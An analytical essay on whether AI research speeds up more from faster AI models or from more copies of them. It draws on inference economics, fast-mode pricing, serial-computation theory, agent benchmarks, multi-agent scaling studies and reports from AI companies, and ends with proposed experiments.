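AI companies now sell some of their models at several speeds, so for the first time someone could speed up a researcher without changing its ability. The companies publish the price of the extra speed but little about how it affects research. More evidence comes from AI systems that run for longer, make more attempts or work in larger groups.

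### What sets an AI's thinking speed

A language model writes one token, or fragment of a word, at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them. In the simplest case that Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works through, with the whole model on one chip, the time per token is the longer of two times:

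- reading: size of the model ÷ speed of the memory
- arithmetic: operations per token × number of requests ÷ operations the chip can do per second

A chip can read a model's parameters once and use them for many requests, so companies process requests together. With parameters stored in 16 bits, an H100 can handle roughly 300 requests at once before the arithmetic takes longer than reading the parameters. Up to that point, running more copies of the model barely slows any of them.

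A company can make each copy faster by splitting the model across several chips, so that each chip reads only part of it. But the chips must exchange results several times in every layer, and the exchanges take longer as more chips are added. Beyond a certain number, adding chips slows the model down, so its speed is limited however much the company spends. For Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, Erdil's formula gives about 240 tokens a second on 26 Nvidia H100 chips. The fastest commercial service he cites that uses Nvidia chips reached about 150.

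At that top speed, each token uses about three times as much chip time as at the cheapest setting. Smaller models can run faster. If the number of layers stays the same, the minimum time per token is proportional to the cube root of the number of parameters, so a model an eighth of the size can run about twice as fast. Greenblatt estimated that companies would gain a similar amount of speed by shrinking their models.

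Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) examines a newer system, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Each request contains 8,000 tokens of text, and the model writes 1,000 tokens in reply. Epoch AI adjusted its formulas to fit 111 real test runs, which added a delay of about five thousandths of a second per token. The adjusted formulas give approximately these speeds:

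| Requests served at once | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 127 |
| 100 | 124 | 12,400 |
| 1,000 | 105 | 105,000 |
| 10,000 | 36 | 356,000 |

Cutting the number of copies from 10,000 to 1,000 makes each one about three times as fast but reduces the rack's total output by 70 percent. Cutting it from 1,000 to one makes the remaining copy only a fifth faster and loses almost all of the rack's potential output. These figures don't include the gains from a common technique in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together. This can triple the writing speed but doesn't remove the limit, so a company that wants much more speed needs a different model or different chips.

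### The price of speed

In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast and charged six times the normal price (Willison, 2026). The premium has since fallen. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $40 per million output tokens at normal speed and $80 for up to 2.5 times the speed. OpenAI's *Fast mode* also lists twice the normal price for up to 2.5 times the speed on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the faster setting runs the same model with no change in its capabilities.

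OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times as fast as normal, at up to 750 tokens a second, on Cerebras chips. Each chip is the size of a whole silicon wafer and has very fast on-chip memory, which shortens the reading step. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists Ultrafast for the newer GPT-6.2 models at three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that.

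Whether speed is worth buying depends on λ, the parallelization exponent. Suppose a service is v times as fast and costs c times as much per token. A fixed budget buys 1/c as many tokens, and each copy uses them v times as quickly, so the budget pays for 1/(c × v) as many copies. In Greenblatt's formula, effective labour then changes by

v / (c × v)^λ

Fast mode at double the price therefore leaves a company with a fifth as many copies, each 2.5 times as fast. Effective labour rises by 31 percent if λ is 0.4 and falls by 19 percent if λ is 0.7. The last column of the next table gives the λ below which fast mode is the better buy.

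| Service | Speed | Price | Copies for the same money | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic fast mode, February 2026 | 2.5 | 6 | 1/15 | 0.34 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI fast modes, November 2026 | 2.5 | 2 | 1/5 | 0.57 |
| Ultrafast, introductory price | 14 | 3 | 1/42 | 0.71 |
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | 14 | 6 | 1/84 | 0.60 |

The Ultrafast rows assume that the GPT-6.2 models gain as much speed as GPT-5.6 Sol did. The better studies of programming teams put λ between about 0.5 and 0.75, so whether to pay for speed is a close choice at current prices. In February, only someone with a very low estimate of λ would have paid for it.

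Prices are an imperfect guide to what speed costs an AI company, because they reflect profit margins and temporary discounts, and the advertised speeds are maximums. Anthropic recommends that customers use normal speed for long autonomous tasks, where it says speed matters less. That may be good advice for someone who starts a job in the evening and wants the result by morning, but a company using AI to improve its next model has more reason to hurry.

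### How fast is 50 times human speed?

Tokens per second convert only roughly into human thinking speeds. Chan and colleagues assume a human researcher thinks at 500,000 tokens a day, which is about 17 tokens a second over eight hours. A speaking rate of 150 words a minute gives a lower figure of about three tokens a second.

| | Tokens per second | Human speed, at 17 tokens a second | Human speed, at 3 tokens a second |
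|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, standard | 53 | 3 | 18 |
| The same model, 2.5 times as fast | 132 | 8 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 750 | 43 | 250 |

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the standard speed of Claude Opus 5. A researcher thinking 50 times as fast as a human would need about 870 tokens a second by the first conversion and 150 by the second. The fastest service on sale is therefore already near or beyond the speed in Greenblatt's imagined AutomatedCorp, at least in text output, though an AI may need far more text than a person for the same thought.

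An agent also spends time running programs and waiting for results. Fast mode mainly speeds up writing tokens and does less to shorten the delay before the first one. If an agent spends half its working time writing tokens, writing them 14 times as fast would make it only 1.9 times as fast overall.

OpenAI's announcement does describe an effect on research: its staff often start a batch of experiments in the evening and check the results the next morning, and with Ultrafast it sees this loop shrinking enough to fit several rounds into one working day. This makes sense if the experiments consist largely of running a model, for example to see how an agent handles a thousand test problems, but would be odd if they were training runs. In experiments of the first kind, a faster model speeds up the experiment as well as the researcher, so the outside pace, e, rises along with thinking speed. The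 announcement promotes a product and gives no measurements, so it is weak evidence about the size of the gain.

### Problems that can't be divided

Computer scientists have a precise version of the idea that some work has to happen in order. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI and illustrates it with Sudoku. A stack of easy puzzles may need as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra people speed up only the stack, because each blank in the hard puzzle depends on the others.

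Formally, a problem is parallel if a network of simple logical operations can solve it in a number of successive steps that grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of N, the size of the problem, and with a total number of operations that grows no faster than some power of N. Otherwise, the problem is inherently serial. The chain of steps may still be shortened, but generally only by using exponentially more operations at once.

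One example is a row of black and white cells that changes each moment according to eight simple rules, known together as Rule 110. Mathematicians have proved that such a row can carry out any computation, so predicting its state after N moments seems to require working through them one by one. The same holds for colliding billiard balls, because someone could in principle build a computer from them. Both conclusions assume that some problems with reasonably fast solutions can't be divided up. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

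This is the best theoretical support for Yudkowsky's view that extra researchers can't replace faster ones. In Greenblatt's formula, a large enough team always matches a fast researcher, but for an inherently serial problem the team needed could be impossibly large.

The theory also applies inside the models. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of successive steps before it answers. When it writes out its reasoning, each new token can build on the earlier ones, so the chain of steps can grow as long as the problem requires. But more steps don't always make this possible. Diffusion models refine random noise over many successive rounds, and Liu and colleagues prove that if each round uses a network of fixed depth, even infinitely many rounds don't let these models solve inherently serial problems. The length of an AI's working record is therefore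 a poor measure of how much of the work had to be sequential.

The hypothesis is still little help in predicting the effect of a 50-fold speed-up. It covers the hardest cases of each problem, and researchers may mostly meet easier ones. They may also accept an approximate answer or ask a coarser question, such as whether a number is prime, which is much easier than finding its factors. The definition also describes what happens as problems grow without limit, so it doesn't show whether a particular project would benefit more from ten fast researchers or from five hundred ordinary ones. Tests that vary the ratio of serial to parallel computation, which Liu and colleagues suggest, would be more informative.

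### One long chain or many short ones

Several studies have compared, on ordinary reasoning problems, using an AI model's token budget for one long chain of reasoning with using it for many short attempts followed by a vote on the answer.

Mirtaheri and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, asked models whether points in a network were connected, which requires following links one after another. They proved that, for some of these networks, one long chain of reasoning can do as much as exponentially many short ones, and their experiments supported this. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, tested five open models on more ordinary reasoning benchmarks. Attempts made in sequence, each able to build on the one before, did better than the same amount of parallel work in about 96 percent of their comparisons.

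In *Does Thinking More Always Help?*, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) made models think longer by adding a prompt such as "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop. Accuracy rose at first, then fell as the models switched from correct answers to wrong ones. Having a model make several separate attempts and choosing the answer by vote was up to 20 percent more accurate for the same number of tokens.

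The two results are compatible because telling a model to keep going is different from giving it an earlier attempt to improve. The second result also doesn't count against speed, since a faster copy can make the separate attempts one after another and then take a vote among them. The value of speed in these studies is therefore the difference in performance between the best mix of long and short chains and the best purely parallel arrangement. That difference is zero for some problems and very large for others.

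All these problems have known answers and need no experiments, and each takes a model minutes at most. Research differs in all three respects, and researchers can also keep partial results for years.

### Research tasks with more time

METR published RE-Bench in 2024 to compare AI agents with human experts on seven tasks in AI research engineering, such as making a program run faster on a given chip. With two hours for each task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours in total, spread over separate attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

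The agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the people, which explains their early lead. But they soon ran out of useful things to try. So for the agents of 2024, working faster helped a lot under a short deadline and much less under a long one.

OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024) tested agents on 75 past machine-learning competitions and measured how often they would have won a medal. An agent built on GPT-4o would have won medals in 8.7 percent of the competitions with 24 hours per run and in 11.8 percent with 100 hours. By the clock argument, thinking four times as fast can't help more than having four times as long, so it would have increased the agent's medals by about a third at most.

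Extra attempts helped more than extra time. An agent built on o1-preview, a stronger model, won a medal in 16.9 percent of competitions with one attempt and in 34.1 percent when the best of eight attempts counted. The second figure overstates the benefit of parallel work unless someone can tell which of the eight attempts is best. This is often possible in AI research, because a faster program or a lower error is easy to recognise.

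OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025), in which agents reproduce published AI papers from scratch, had results similar to RE-Bench's. On a small set of papers, o1 was ahead of people with doctoral training in the first hours, but by 48 hours the people had scored 41 percent and o1 27 percent.

These numbers no longer describe current AI. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from tasks that take seconds in 2023. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI finished with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 can work on an unclear engineering problem for days. An agent that no longer runs out of ideas after two hours should gain more from extra speed, but we can't tell from the early results how much more.

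Newer benchmark tables rarely help, because they report one final score for each model. For example, most of the scores in Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.2 with its rivals come from the highest available effort setting. Calculating the value of speed would require a current model's full curve of score against time, with the chips used for experiments held fixed. The share of time the agent spent writing would then show how much of the benefit came from thinking.

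### More agents on one problem

Other experiments vary how many AI agents cooperate. Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, linked up to a thousand agents, each of which improved on the work of others. As agents were added, results improved slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. This looks more like Trammell's ceiling on useful headcount than a fixed λ, but the tasks were short and the models were weak by current standards.

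*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, in 180 combinations of task, team and model, with equal computing budgets. On a financial analysis task that divides easily, a team with a central coordinator scored 81 percent higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than a single agent. Messages between agents used up tokens that a single agent could have used for reasoning.

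The two tasks differ as the distinction between serial and parallel work predicts. Looking for a single λ could therefore mislead, because λ would be positive if fitted to the first task and negative if fitted to the second, even with the same models and method of coordination. AI research contains both kinds of task, in proportions that nobody has measured.

Comparisons between one agent and several should give both the same total amount of computing. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a lead agent with several helpers did 90 percent better than a single agent on its internal test of online research. But systems of this kind used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and on a related test the number of tokens used explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. The helpers may have improved results mainly by letting the system use more computing on the question.

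By November 2026, Anthropic described Fable 5.2 as able to coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents, or even more than a thousand. This suggests that the limit on useful headcount has risen quickly, as Trammell expected it would when automation begins. But Anthropic doesn't compare the results of using a thousand agents with those of using a hundred, so it's unclear whether the larger number achieves much more.

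### Ten thousand agents and two companies

The most striking use of many agents so far is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to a Live Science report of September 2026. That is about 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years for a single agent running without a break.

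The result shows that a very large team of AI agents can make a major discovery, but not how large the team needed to be. The proof would look the same if 9,000 of the agents had been duplicating each other's work, and OpenAI didn't publish the same attempt with 1,000 agents, either at the same speed or at ten times the speed.

It does limit the serial depth of the work, since no chain of thought could have lasted longer than 88 hours. An agent writing 53 tokens a second would produce about 17 million tokens in that time, which Chan and colleagues' conversion equates to 34 days of a human researcher's work. At Ultrafast's 750 tokens a second, the equivalent would be about 475 working days, or roughly two years. So unless the agents were faster than anything then on sale, the remaining steps needed at most about two working years of sequential human thinking.

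That limit applies only to the work that remained when the agents started. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. A good hint could have replaced a long stretch of serial thinking. Mathematics also consists almost entirely of thinking, so both more agents and faster agents should help more there than in AI research.

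Evidence about whole companies is more relevant to AI research but harder to interpret. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of this speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. It had access to internal data, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

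Even if all of the doubling came from AI, many combinations of speed and number could have produced it. With Davidson and Houlden's exponents, it would take ten times as many researchers with the same speed and judgement, or the same number thinking four times as fast. Better judgement alone could also have produced it. Anthropic's AI systems became more capable, cheaper to run in large numbers and available at higher speeds over the same period, so we can't tell how much of the doubling came from each change.

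Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt reported that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. People do that work at human speed, however quickly the AI writes code. If that work took up most of the time, making the AI ten times as fast would hardly have sped up the company's progress, and the report would be evidence of a human bottleneck rather than of low returns to speed.

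It is also unclear how much the two companies differ. They measured progress in different ways. In late November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building later AI models a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, whereas the earlier report had attributed one model's unusually good score to more computing power and organisational investment. Neither company's record can be used to estimate σ, the speed elasticity, without figures for how fast the AI researchers ran, how many there were and how long they waited for people or chips.

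### Experiments that could separate speed from number

Trammell proposes an experiment to measure the effect of using more AI agents, in which larger and larger groups would work on the same well-defined problem for the same fixed time. His example of such a problem is a public contest based on NanoGPT, in which programmers compete to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as quickly as possible. They have cut the training time from 45 minutes to under three.

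Every group would start with the same program, so a difference in results would come from the size of the group rather than from harder problems. Researchers could find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, then improve the coordination tools and measure how far that point moves. This would give estimates of both λ and the maximum useful headcount.

His second proposal is to test whether each past improvement in the NanoGPT contest works without the others, which requires no new discoveries. Suppose two changes each cut the training time by 20 percent when applied separately, and by 36 percent together. Their effects are then independent, so two people could have found them at the same time. If the second change helps only once the first is in place, people probably had to find them in order.

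The test could be wrong in both directions. Two changes might work independently even though nobody would have thought of the second without seeing the first. Asking the people who made the changes where their ideas came from would help with this problem. Conversely, someone with enough chips to try many combinations could have found two changes together even though they depend on each other.

Neither test seems to have been carried out yet. Trammell wrote in July 2026 that the question had barely been studied. Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the contest's history for another purpose in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*. They gave AI agents one record-holding program at a time and asked them to reproduce the next improvement, which was hard for the agents of that year even with detailed hints. This measures the agents' skill but doesn't show whether the improvements had to come in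 that order.

Neither of Trammell's tests would vary thinking speed, but the new price lists make it possible to add that. A laboratory could give the same problem, deadline, number of agents and chips to one model at normal speed, at fast mode's speed and at Ultrafast's. Unlike a trial with slightly faster researchers, a 14-fold difference could show whether σ stays constant or falls as Amdahl's law predicts. If σ is 0.6 at the model's normal speed, the two assumptions predict these rates of progress:

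| Speed of the AI | Amdahl's law | Constant σ |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 times normal | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 14 times normal | 2.3 | 4.9 |

Researchers would have to convert the trial's results into rates of progress, for example by recording how long each group took to cut the training time to the same target. The trial would also need many repetitions, since luck affects when an agent finds a good idea. Because each NanoGPT run takes only a few minutes, thinking probably makes up a larger share of the work than in research whose experiments occupy thousands of chips for weeks. A high σ in the contest would therefore not rule out a low one in the research that produces the largest models.
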